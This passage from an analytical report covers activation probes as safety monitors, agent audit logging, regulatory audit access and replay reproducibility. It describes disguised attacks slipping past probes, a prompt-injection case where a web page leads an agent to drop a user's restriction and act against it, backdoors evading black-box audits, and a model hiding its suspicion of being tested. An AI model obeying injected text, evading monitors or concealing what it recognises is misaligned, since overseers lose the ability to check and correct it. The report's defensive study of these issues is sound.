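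The probes in the study read hidden states from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes a user's prompt. If a probe's score passes a threshold, Google can step in before the model answers normally. Having a comparably capable language model check every prompt instead might double the cost of the service. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model checkers in the study.

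Cyberattacks are hard for any classifier to detect because many harmless requests resemble harmful ones. A security engineer may ask how a famous breach worked, or a student may ask for help with a training exercise. Kramár and colleagues included such requests in their tests, along with ordinary coding prompts, conversations that gradually became harmful, and disguised attacks.

### Why long prompts defeated the probes

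The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on very long ones. They made the long attacks by adding a harmful request to large amounts of ordinary code. The simplest probe, which scores each token and averages the scores, missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

Averaging token scores over a long prompt can obscure a short harmful request. If 20 harmful tokens appear in a prompt of 900,000, they make up about 0.002% of the tokens, so even very high scores on them hardly change the average.

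The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks, even though it should do better because it learns to give suspicious tokens more weight. Its softmax weights must add up to 1, so a suspicious token's share can shrink as the prompt gets longer. Suppose one suspicious token has an attention score of 8 and all the others have 0. Before rescaling, softmax gives the suspicious token a weight of about 2,981 and each of the others a weight of 1. The suspicious token then gets 94% of the total weight in a prompt of 200 tokens, but only 0.3% in a prompt of 900,000.

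Kramár and colleagues therefore replaced the average with a maximum. In their MultiMax probe, a small neural network first transforms the hidden state of each token $j$ into a vector $y_j$. The probe has $H$ heads, each with its own learned weights $v_h$, and its score is

$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\,\bigl(v_h^{\top} y_j\bigr).$$

Each head takes the highest token score in the prompt, and the probe adds these scores together. Adding harmless text can't lower the result, so the probe missed only 0.4% of long attacks.

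Longer text can raise the probe's score, though, because each extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless 900,000-token prompt would set off the probe about 59% of the time. The MultiMax probe wrongly flagged 7.8% of ordinary long prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82%.

The design that the researchers selected for further tests is a compromise. It computes a weighted average over each window of ten neighbouring tokens and then takes the highest result. For one head and a window ending at token $t$, the average is

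$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the token's score and $\alpha_j$ is its attention weight. A short harmful passage can still dominate its own window, however long the prompt is, but one odd token is less likely to set off the alarm alone.

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed disguised attacks | Weighted error |
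|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of token scores | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Windows, then maximum (selected) | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

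The weighted error covers these tests and five others. It counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and providers want to avoid blocking normal users. A probe can therefore have an error of 2.64% and still miss more than 40% of the disguised attacks.

The paper's text doesn't always match its results. Kramár and colleagues write that the attention probe raises too many alarms on long prompts, but their table shows no false alarms and many missed attacks. They also write that a variant of the selected probe outperformed all the language models, but its weighted error of 2.50% was higher than those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. "Comparable", the word they use elsewhere, is a fairer description.

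### Asking a language model about the uncertain cases

A probe and a language model can work together, as McKenzie and colleagues also suggested. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for the probe's score, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. A prompt passes if its score is at or below $\tau_1$ and counts as an attack if its score is at or above $\tau_2$. If the score falls between them, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the prompt and decides.

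The selected probe and Flash together had a lower error than either classifier alone when Flash was consulted in about 8% of cases. Past a certain point, consulting Flash more often made the results worse, so the probe must have been right about some prompts that Flash misjudged.

The size of this advantage is uncertain. Most of the error ranges overlap, and the researchers drew the cost curves by trying different thresholds on the test data. They consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter. There is stronger evidence that a provider can save most of the cost of a language model without losing much accuracy.

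The main weakness is that people can disguise an attack. For one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as part of a story, and a separate check confirmed that the answers were still harmful. The selected probe missed 42% of these prompts, while Flash, which read only text, missed 21%, so reading hidden states gave no special protection here. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

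The study's probes classify what a user asks for, and the paper leaves probes on the model's output to future work. If an agent invents a test result after a harmless request, the request probes are not designed to detect it. Google's use of them is evidence that reading hidden states is practical in a large public service, but not that Google checks its agents' honesty this way.

### Anthropic's classifiers

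Anthropic has tested a similar defence for Claude. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reads hidden states from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, the model it protects, instead of from one layer in the middle. On a model the size of Qwen3-8B, such a probe would read 147,456 numbers per token, compared with 4,096 for a single layer.

The researchers fine-tuned another copy of Sonnet 4 as a text classifier and used it to label each training example with a probability of harm. The probe was therefore trained to give different scores to an exchange rated 70% likely to be harmful and one rated 99%. Because it learned to imitate a model that reads text, the probe, like those of McKenzie and colleagues, is poor evidence that hidden states reveal harm missing from the text.

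In attack tests, the best probe performed nearly as well as classifiers built from other language models, including a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The paper concludes that linear probes could serve as the first stage of a larger defence.

The researchers tried such a two-stage arrangement, in which the probe's score determines whether the small classifier also examines an exchange. In Google's version, the language model's decision replaces the probe's. Anthropic's version averages the two scores and converts the average into a probability. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the average is 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance of harm. An attacker then has to lower the combined score, so fooling the classifier alone may not be enough.

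A deployer couldn't run either company's probe, even with the probe's learned weights, because the probe needs hidden states that the provider doesn't send. For the same reason, the deployer couldn't run a probe for its own concerns, such as whether its agent hides failed tool calls. It would have to use an open-weight model or persuade the provider to run the probe.

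## What audits record and what access auditors receive

After an incident, a deployer or an outside auditor usually starts with the agent's logs. Technical standards and laws influence what those logs contain. Separate rules determine whether an auditor can also examine the model.

### What a tracing standard records

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for monitoring software. Under its conventions for generative AI, an agent's software writes a record, called a span, each time it calls a model or runs a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists 50 fields for these records, not counting deprecated ones.

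| Group | Examples of fields |
|---|---|
| Identity | Agent, conversation, provider, model version |
| Settings | Temperature, random seed, token limit |
| Content | System instructions, input messages, output messages |
| Tools | Name, definition, arguments, result |
| Retrieval | Search text, documents found |
| Usage | Input tokens, output tokens, reasoning tokens |

None of these fields holds a hidden state or the contents of a KV cache. The only two fields about the cache count the input tokens that the provider read from it and wrote to it. Another field, for services that turn text into an embedding vector on request, records only the vector's number of dimensions. The list also has no field for token probabilities.

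Logs may omit even the text that an agent reads and writes. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, software shouldn't record instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are sensitive and often large. If a user asks an agent about the weather in Paris and the agent calls a tool named `get_weather`, a log with the default settings could show the tool's name and the number of tokens used, but not the city, the weather report or the agent's answer. For production systems that handle a lot of sensitive text, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the log.

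A log with every field filled in may still not allow a replay, because the content fields hold messages instead of the exact tokens. For an open-weight model, an investigator can usually rebuild the tokens if the deployer also recorded the template and tokenizer that converted the messages. OpenTelemetry allows software to filter or truncate input messages before storing them, and a truncated message would make an exact replay impossible.

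OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development", so parts of it may change. The project has also moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository.

### The duty to keep logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow for the "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system", according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. These systems include certain recruitment and credit-scoring tools. The requirement doesn't apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, it starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I.

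The logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after it goes on sale, and monitoring how it operates in use. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the article requires logs to include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

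Article 12 doesn't mention hidden states, KV caches, prompts, reasoning text or tool calls, so what must be logged depends largely on what counts as a relevant event. A rollback that leaves the old cache in place could qualify, since Zhang and Yang's experiments showed that this can lead an agent to send a confidential report to the wrong person. The log would need to record only whether the application had reset the cache, not the cache's contents. The article's wording allows such a rollback to be treated as a relevant event but doesn't require it.

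Under the Act, a company that builds a recruitment agent on OpenAI's model and sells it under its own name is the "provider" of that recruitment system. OpenAI still runs the model and holds the internal state, so the company may have no internal state to log, even though it has a legal duty to log the system's operation.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* describes current logs as typically covering inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper argues that such logs are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together, because many serious failures result from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which a list of system events doesn't capture. Adding internal state to the logs wouldn't capture these problems either.

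### What researchers propose to record

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey agents whose behaviour depends on state kept from earlier interactions. They define this state to include memories, task lists, permissions, credentials, unfinished commitments and audit records. For each item, they ask what permits it to influence an action, who may use it and for what, whether it can change, where it came from, whether its effects are reversible, and whether it serves as evidence, a preference or a command. In the 435 works they coded, research focused more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing or removing it. They do not present this collection as a complete census of the field.

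One of the survey's five principles is that a deletion should extend to everything derived from the deleted record. A KV cache is derived from text, so an application breaks this principle if it deletes a message but keeps the cache computed from it. An auditor could check for this without interpreting the numbers in the cache.

Shah and Kathrotia propose that an agent's software write eight kinds of record, which would support such a check. One is the rollback record. The others cover the points where the software brings in a tool result, assembles the prompt, compacts the history, writes to memory, consolidates memories, takes an action or delegates a task. Each record identifies what went in and what came out, who acted and with whose approval, and which checks the software ran. It also contains a hash of the previous record, so a later edit or deletion breaks the chain of hashes.

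The records for actions and rollbacks identify the server's KV cache but don't contain the cache itself or any hidden states.

| Record | Prompts and emitted text | KV cache | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry | Optional | Token counts | No field |
| Article 12 | Not specified | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Shah and Kathrotia | Hashes, with full text stored separately | Identifiers | Not recorded |

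Shah and Kathrotia have the agent's software write these records because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Researchers who read hidden states have the same worry about reasoning text. The records show what information reached the model and by what route, while hidden states may show what the model did with it.

In one of Shah and Kathrotia's examples, an agent reads a web page that contains a malicious instruction. The page is long, so the agent compacts its history and drops a restriction the user had set. It then saves content from the page to memory. In a later session, the agent retrieves that memory and takes a prohibited action, and a rollback afterward leaves the old cache in place. With the full set of records, an auditor could trace the action back to the web page, see which restriction had disappeared, and find that nobody had reset the cache, all without using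 a probe.

In the researchers' simulated runs, the full records identified the step that caused the failure in 98.3% of faulty runs. Without the fields for approvals and cache identifiers, the figure was 65%, and without the fields that link inputs to outputs, it was 48.3%. Records in the OpenTelemetry format identified it in 10.8% of faulty runs and also led to 35% of fault-free runs being wrongly flagged, mostly because the format lacked lasting records of which actions someone had approved. The researchers planted the faults themselves, and the design assumes that nobody has compromised the server, so a provider or intruder who altered a cache directly but left its identifier unchanged could escape notice.

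Existing logs often lack information much simpler than hidden states. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed recorded agent runs through an automatic monitor. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. They also cite a study of failures in groups of agents, where the best of three initial methods found the responsible step only 14.2% of the time. For many deployers, adding timestamps and approvals to the log would be a more useful first step than capturing hidden states.

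### Levels of access to a model

An auditor can learn what happened in a run from its log, but needs access to the model to carry out new tests. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Can the auditor read hidden states? |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | No |
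| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Only if the provider includes them |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any process on the model, without copying its weights | Yes |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients, and the ability to fine-tune | Yes |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, deployment details, results of internal tests | No |

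Gradients show how a small change to an input or weight would alter the output. "De facto white-box" access matters most for closed models, because it lets auditors study a model without obtaining its weights. For example, an auditor could train a probe or run a verbalizer through the provider's system.

When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside audits of closed models were voluntary and, as far as the public knew, mostly black-box. They give several reasons why black-box access isn't enough. A model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones might cause trouble and can easily miss a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger.

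Black-box auditors can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a service refuses a dangerous request, they can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it, so they can't predict what would happen if somebody got past the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

White-box access helps with these problems in three main ways. Auditors can use gradients to search efficiently for harmful inputs, fine-tune the model to bring out dangerous abilities it doesn't normally display, and use interpretability tools on its hidden states. Only the last depends on interpreting what a model represents, so the first two would still support Casper and colleagues' argument if verbalizers turned out to be too unreliable for audits.

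### The case for black-box audits

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, which they consider a good balance between what auditors need and what companies want to protect. The same black-box test works on systems with very different designs and still works after a developer changes the model, whereas a probe must be retrained for each new model. Black-box tests also take fewer resources, so auditors can repeat them often, and they can include situations that haven't happened yet.

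Cen and Alur's other main argument is that queries give more conclusive evidence than other kinds of access. If an auditor sends a query and receives a harmful answer, the system has definitely produced that answer. The experiments with verbalizers support this argument, since a false statement in a description may come from the verbalizer instead of the model under examination.

They also suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as "this hint has no effect on the answers", and decides in advance how much evidence it would take to reject it. In the earlier example, a model gave the hinted answer in 18 of 30 runs with the hint and 3 of 30 without it. If the hint did nothing, those 21 answers would be spread over the 60 runs by chance. The probability that 18 or more of them would fall among the 30 hinted runs is

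$$\sum_{k=18}^{21}\frac{\binom{30}{k}\binom{30}{21-k}}{\binom{60}{21}} \approx 0.00005,$$

or about 1 in 20,000. An auditor could confidently reject the presumption without seeing a single hidden state.

Cen and Alur compare this presumption to the one in a court case, where one side carries the burden of proof. The choice of presumption matters a lot when data are scarce. If the law presumes a system safe, a small and inconclusive audit leaves it in use, while the opposite presumption keeps it off the market until the developer produces better evidence.

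The two papers differ most clearly over what an audit should establish. Cen and Alur's case study is New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which requires a yearly audit of whether a tool has a disparate impact on protected groups. An auditor can measure that from the tool's decisions. Casper and colleagues object that a system may pass a simple statistical test and still have undesirable biases in its reasoning. The decisions are the relevant evidence if the law prohibits unequal outcomes, but an auditor may need more than the decisions if it prohibits certain reasons for them. Current tools for reading hidden states, however, provide only weak evidence of why a model gave an answer.

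The papers are fairly close on other points. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits can't show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and they suggest adding grey-box information, such as token probabilities, where necessary. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have more access when an audit calls for more scrutiny, and to state what access they had, because finding no problems in a few hundred queries is weaker evidence than finding none in a full examination of the model.

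Neither side's preferred access is sufficient for investigating a past run, since a replay also requires the full token record.

### The European Commission's powers

EU law gives the European Commission much more access than a private auditor normally gets. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose AI model if it has too little information to judge whether the provider complies with the Act, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can fine a provider that refuses access.

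Article 92 doesn't mention weights or internal state, but the rules for applying it list the kinds of access the European Commission may request. Under Article 2 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), these include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The Commission may also request every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

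Hidden states and KV caches would fit the ordinary meaning of "system state", although the regulation doesn't name them and Article 2 doesn't define the phrase. Inspecting the state would include using a probe or a lens, and modifying it would include experiments like the one in which researchers replaced "spider" with "ant". With the weights, the Commission's experts could also compute hidden states on their own machines, however "system state" is interpreted.

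Several other conditions in the regulation deal with practical obstacles. The Commission can set minimum speeds for the access it receives, and the provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record its tests, which addresses Casper and colleagues' concern that developers might adjust a model to perform well on questions they have seen. When choosing experts, the Commission must consider their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

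These powers cover only access that is appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, so the Commission can't routinely ask for everything. The phrase "during interaction" describes a live session, and Article 2 doesn't require providers to keep caches from earlier sessions. Only the Commission and its experts hold these powers, so a deployer whose agent has deleted the wrong files can't use them to examine the provider's servers.

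The Commission has been able to request access since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or by using another method. The Code involves outside evaluators before any dispute with the Commission. Signatories must have independent external evaluators test their models, according to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, unless they can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

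### Annual audits in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that earlier laws in California and New York impose transparency and reporting duties but do not require such audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the audits apply to frontier-model developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. The audits begin on 1 January 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

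The law firm Wilson Sonsini summarises the access rule as covering "all materials reasonably necessary to complete the audit", including unredacted versions of published documents. What counts as reasonably necessary depends on what the auditor has to judge, which is whether the developer complies with the law's requirements for its safety framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the law as requiring each large developer to publish this framework, which covers matters such as assessing catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its models.

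An auditor can often check whether a developer followed its framework by reading documents and interviewing staff. If the framework requires a test before each release, the auditor needs to see the test results and when the developer obtained them. Hidden states would become relevant if the developer relied on them as a safeguard. Suppose the developer promised in its framework that a probe would detect 90% of requests for help with cyberattacks. The auditor could reasonably ask for the probe's test results and perhaps for permission to run it on new examples. It would be harder to argue that the auditor needs unrestricted access to the model's internal state to check compliance.

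The arrangement also differs from an evaluation by the Commission because the developer chooses and hires the auditor. Cen and Alur would call this auditor "external", since they reserve "third-party" for auditors whom the audited company doesn't pay. The Illinois law uses "third party" for an auditor the developer retains. The distinction matters because the developer and its auditor may have to decide between themselves which materials are "reasonably necessary".

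### Checking what a provider reports

Developers sometimes publish findings from reading hidden states, and some are harder for outsiders to check than others. Anthropic's estimate of how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so in writing is among the hardest. To check it, an outsider would need the responses Anthropic examined, the verbalizer it trained for Opus 4.6, and white-box or de facto white-box access to the model. Researchers can train similar verbalizers on open-weight models and study how often they make mistakes, but this tests the method and can't confirm the estimate for Opus 4.6.

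An auditor with outside-the-box access could more easily verify Anthropic's explanation for the model's unexpected language switches by searching the training data for the faulty examples.

Full reasoning text is hard to place in Casper and colleagues' levels of access because it is model output, yet providers such as OpenAI withhold it from customers. An evaluator who receives it, as the UK's AI Security Institute did, can check a provider's claims about monitorability much better than a customer can, even without access to the model's hidden states.

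## Why audit pipelines leave internal state out

The documents that govern agent logs mostly leave out hidden states and KV caches without explaining why. The closest thing to a stated reason is OpenTelemetry's advice that software shouldn't record text by default, because text is sensitive and often large. Internal state is just as sensitive and usually much larger. Other likely reasons are that the tools for reading internal state are unreliable, providers want to protect their models, and auditors' contracts and software are designed for text. These are mostly inferences from technical and commercial facts, not explanations from providers or auditors.

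### What it costs to keep a cache

Providers complain publicly about the cost of caches, though not in connection with audits. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report by the developer DeepSeek on a model for long agent runs, describes computation, storage and data transfer as the main obstacle to cheaper deployment. Large KV caches take up fast memory and disk space, and audit copies would need space on the same disks.

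Suppose an operator handles 10,000 agent runs a day, each 100,000 tokens long, and keeps the records for 30 days. The table is based on an assumed storage price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month and excludes the cost of moving the data.

| What the operator keeps | One run | 300,000 runs | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.4 MB | 120 GB | $2.40 |
| KV cache, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 89 MB | 26.7 TB | $530 |
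| KV cache, Qwen3-8B | 14.7 GB | 4,400 TB | $88,000 |
| KV cache and all hidden states, Qwen3-8B | 44.2 GB | 13,300 TB | $265,000 |

The cost argument is much weaker for DeepSeek's model than for Qwen3-8B, even though DeepSeek's is far larger, with 552 billion parameters in its main network. Its main cache takes up only 890 bytes per token, because groups of layers share keys and values and the model stores them as 4-bit numbers. That figure doesn't include a separate short-lived cache of the most recent 128 tokens, or any hidden states. DeepSeek keeps the main cache for at least 72 hours to speed up repeat requests, so an investigator who reached the company within three days could ask for it.

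The best reply to the cost argument is that an operator can keep the tokens and replay only the runs that someone wants to investigate. Replaying a 100,000-token run on Qwen3-8B takes roughly 4.5 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, about a third for the weights and the rest for attention. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured matrix multiplication at up to 527 trillion operations per second on their GPU. At a third of that speed, the replay would take about 26 seconds and, at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, cost about 2 cents. Storing the same run's cache for a month would cost 29 cents.

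An operator can also combine the two approaches. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three ways to handle the part of the cache that covers recent tokens: store all of it, save it at regular intervals, or store none of it and recompute what is needed. DeepSeek chooses among them based on the deployment.

### Why a replay may not match the original

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

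Thinking Machines Lab traced differences between runs mainly to batching, not to the unpredictable timing of parallel processors, which many engineers had blamed. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the fastest way to add up the numbers depends on how many requests are in the batch, so one customer's result can depend on how busy the server is. The lab sent the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times under greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and type of GPUs can also change a model's answers.

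An audit replay can't diverge like this, because the record fixes every token. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) fed recorded outputs back through a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed. The copy would have chosen the recorded token at more than 98% of positions. The remaining differences in hidden states shouldn't change a probe's result if its score is far from the threshold, but they could change a borderline result. They would also cause any check that requires an exact match to fail.

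Developers can remove these differences, but doing so usually makes the model run slower. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant software, which adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers matched, but a speed test on Qwen3-8B took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of the SGLang server reduced this overhead from about 61.5% to 34.35%, and calls exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem". DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the batch-invariant software it wrote for *DeepSeek-V4*.

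Making one request reproducible can slow down others that don't need it. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server produced 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and the rate fell to 415. Their own system generates tokens at full speed, rechecks them in fixed-size groups, and redoes any that differ. It does this only for requests that need reproducible answers, and Gond and colleagues list auditing among the uses. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the standard software but fixes the size and shape of the batch. *CoRun* (2026) also relies on scheduling instead of rewriting every operation.

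A server's "deterministic" setting doesn't guarantee an exact replay. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) generated answers one token at a time, then fed the same tokens as a prompt into a separate copy of the server, much as an auditor would. They compared the token scores bit for bit at 384 positions.

| Server and setting | Exact matches, Llama-3.1-8B | Exact matches, Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
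| vLLM, default | 53 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 384 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 384 | 192 |
| SGLang, default | 59 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 384 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 3 | 3 |
| Vosti | 384 | 384 |

FlashAttention 3 and Triton are different versions of the attention software. All the tests used one type of GPU, so they don't show what happens when an auditor has different hardware. Qin and colleagues point out that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug, and these comparisons count any difference in a score, however small, as a mismatch. Their server, Vosti, matched in every test, but it is slower than the default settings of vLLM and SGLang.

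DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash adds a further complication because its server deliberately approximates part of the cache. If the cache of recent tokens has expired, the server recomputes it from the last 128 tokens, although an exact result would require 128 tokens for every layer involved. The internal state of later tokens then depends on where the reused part of the cache ended, so two runs with identical weights and tokens can have different internal states. DeepSeek reports a negligible effect on answer quality, but an exact replay would also need a log of what the server reused and recomputed.

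### Whether a second auditor could repeat a finding

An auditor with an exact copy of the internal state still needs a probe or verbalizer to interpret it, and someone has to train a new one for each model and layer. The choice of layer can determine what the auditor finds, as it did in Anthropic's audit of the Haiku variant.

To check a verbalizer's description of a closed model, a second auditor would need the same weights, token record and layer, and would have to ask the provider for them again. They could train a different verbalizer instead, but verbalizers produce false details, so if the two descriptions disagreed, nobody could tell from the descriptions alone which was right. The researchers who build these tools have documented the tools' errors. Auditors may avoid the tools for that reason, but this is only an inference.

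The objection is strongest for motives and suspicions, which have no independent record, and weaker for properties that people can label. Because Kramár and colleagues knew which prompts were cyberattack requests, they could measure how many their Gemini probes missed. An outside auditor could repeat that test with new prompts without having to agree with Google about what the hidden states mean.

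Rounding differences needn't prevent an auditor from repeating a computation either. Karvonen and colleagues first measure how much results vary between systems they trust, then flag only differences outside that range. An auditor could set a tolerance for probe scores in the same way. If honest replays moved a score by at most 0.02, a change from 1.50 to 1.51 would be within tolerance, but a change to 3 would need an explanation.

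### Protecting the model

A provider may worry that detailed access would help someone copy its model, and research gives some grounds for this. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) shows that an attacker who knows nothing about a model's weights can recover part of the model using only queries sent through the provider's interface. The attack targets the final matrix, which converts hidden states into token scores. In Qwen3-8B, this matrix has about 622 million numbers, or roughly 8% of the weights. The risk depends on how much detail the interface returns, and hidden states are more detailed than token probabilities.

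Someone can also copy a model's abilities without recovering its weights, by training another model on its outputs. For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to match their token probabilities. This method is a routine part of DeepSeek's development, so a provider has reason to be careful with detailed outputs. Text can also serve as training data, and observers suspected this was why OpenAI encrypted the messages between Codex agents.

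Unlike an anonymous customer, however, an auditor is known to the provider, which can limit the number of queries, return probe scores instead of whole vectors, and require a confidentiality agreement. The European Commission can already request a model's weights, so a provider in the EU can't assume that secrecy will justify a refusal. Secrecy is also a weak reason for a provider not to store internal state on its own machines, although every extra copy must also be protected from theft.

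### Private content in caches

Stored hidden states need the same protection as users' text, and private information can be recovered from caches too. *LCGuard* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) measured this in groups of agents that pass each other caches through LatentMAS. Some of the agents' inputs were private, and a simulated attacker who could see the caches but not the inputs trained a decoder to reconstruct those inputs.

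LCGuard, the defence they propose, changes each cache before the agent sends it. If $\phi$ stands for the settings of this transformation and $\psi$ for those of the attacker's decoder, the training described in the paper amounts to

$$\min_{\phi}\max_{\psi}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}-\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the agents' error on their task, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the decoder's error in reconstructing the private input, and $\beta$ sets how much weight privacy gets. The decoder tries to make its own error small, while the transformation tries to make that error large without spoiling the task. (The paper prints a plus sign where this formula has a minus, which contradicts its own description of the training.)

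The table gives results for four Qwen3-4B agents working in sequence on a privacy benchmark called PrivacyLens.

| Protection | Attack success | Task accuracy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 72.0% | 0.780 |
| Training agents to respect privacy (PrivAct) | 84.5% | 70.0% | 0.612 |
| Adding noise to the caches (ADAPT) | 33.2% | 42.0% | 0.285 |
| LCGuard, one agent at a time | 25.9% | 67.1% | 0.650 |
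| LCGuard, all agents together | 21.6% | 71.0% | 0.710 |

PrivAct cut the measured leak rate from 58% to 18%, but the attack on the caches worked almost as well as before. So even when agents' behaviour respects privacy, a reviewer can't assume that their caches are free of private information. Adding noise protects the caches much better but removes much of the information the agents need. LCGuard's results look better on both counts, though the attack still succeeded about a fifth of the time and might succeed more often with a different decoder.

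The paper's results for Llama-3.1-8B may contain a mistake. Each of the five methods has identical attack-success and helpfulness figures on two benchmarks, in both arrangements of the agents. That is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the Qwen and Gemma results are safer evidence.

LCGuard is meant for caches that agents send each other, so it wouldn't solve an auditor's privacy problem. If a provider applied it only to the auditor's copy, the auditor would examine numbers the agent never used.

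The privacy objection is weaker if the auditor may already read the whole transcript, since the cache probably reveals little more about the users. Text is easier to redact than a cache, though. An operator can black out a patient's name in a transcript, but in a cache, the entries for later tokens may also carry information about the name, because the model attended to it when computing their keys and values. The operator could replace the name in the text and replay the run, but the resulting internal state would come from the new run, not the one being audited.

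### Contracts, skills and software

An auditor hired by a deployer usually has no contract with the provider, and the auditor's software probably follows formats such as OpenTelemetry's, which have no field for internal state. An auditor who can judge whether a loan decision followed the rules also may not know how to train a probe. No survey of auditors supports this explanation, but it fits current standards and access arrangements.

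Server operators' habits may also matter. Gond and colleagues suggest that cost and engineering effort may be why operators mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification, not for everyday service. If a server handled a run in its ordinary mode, an auditor can't later make that run exactly reproducible.

These obstacles are easier to remove than the technical ones. OpenTelemetry's format for agents is still in development and could gain a field for probe scores or cache identifiers. A deployer could negotiate access for an auditor in its contract with the provider. An auditing firm could hire specialists, as the Commission can for its evaluations.

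### Arrangements short of full access

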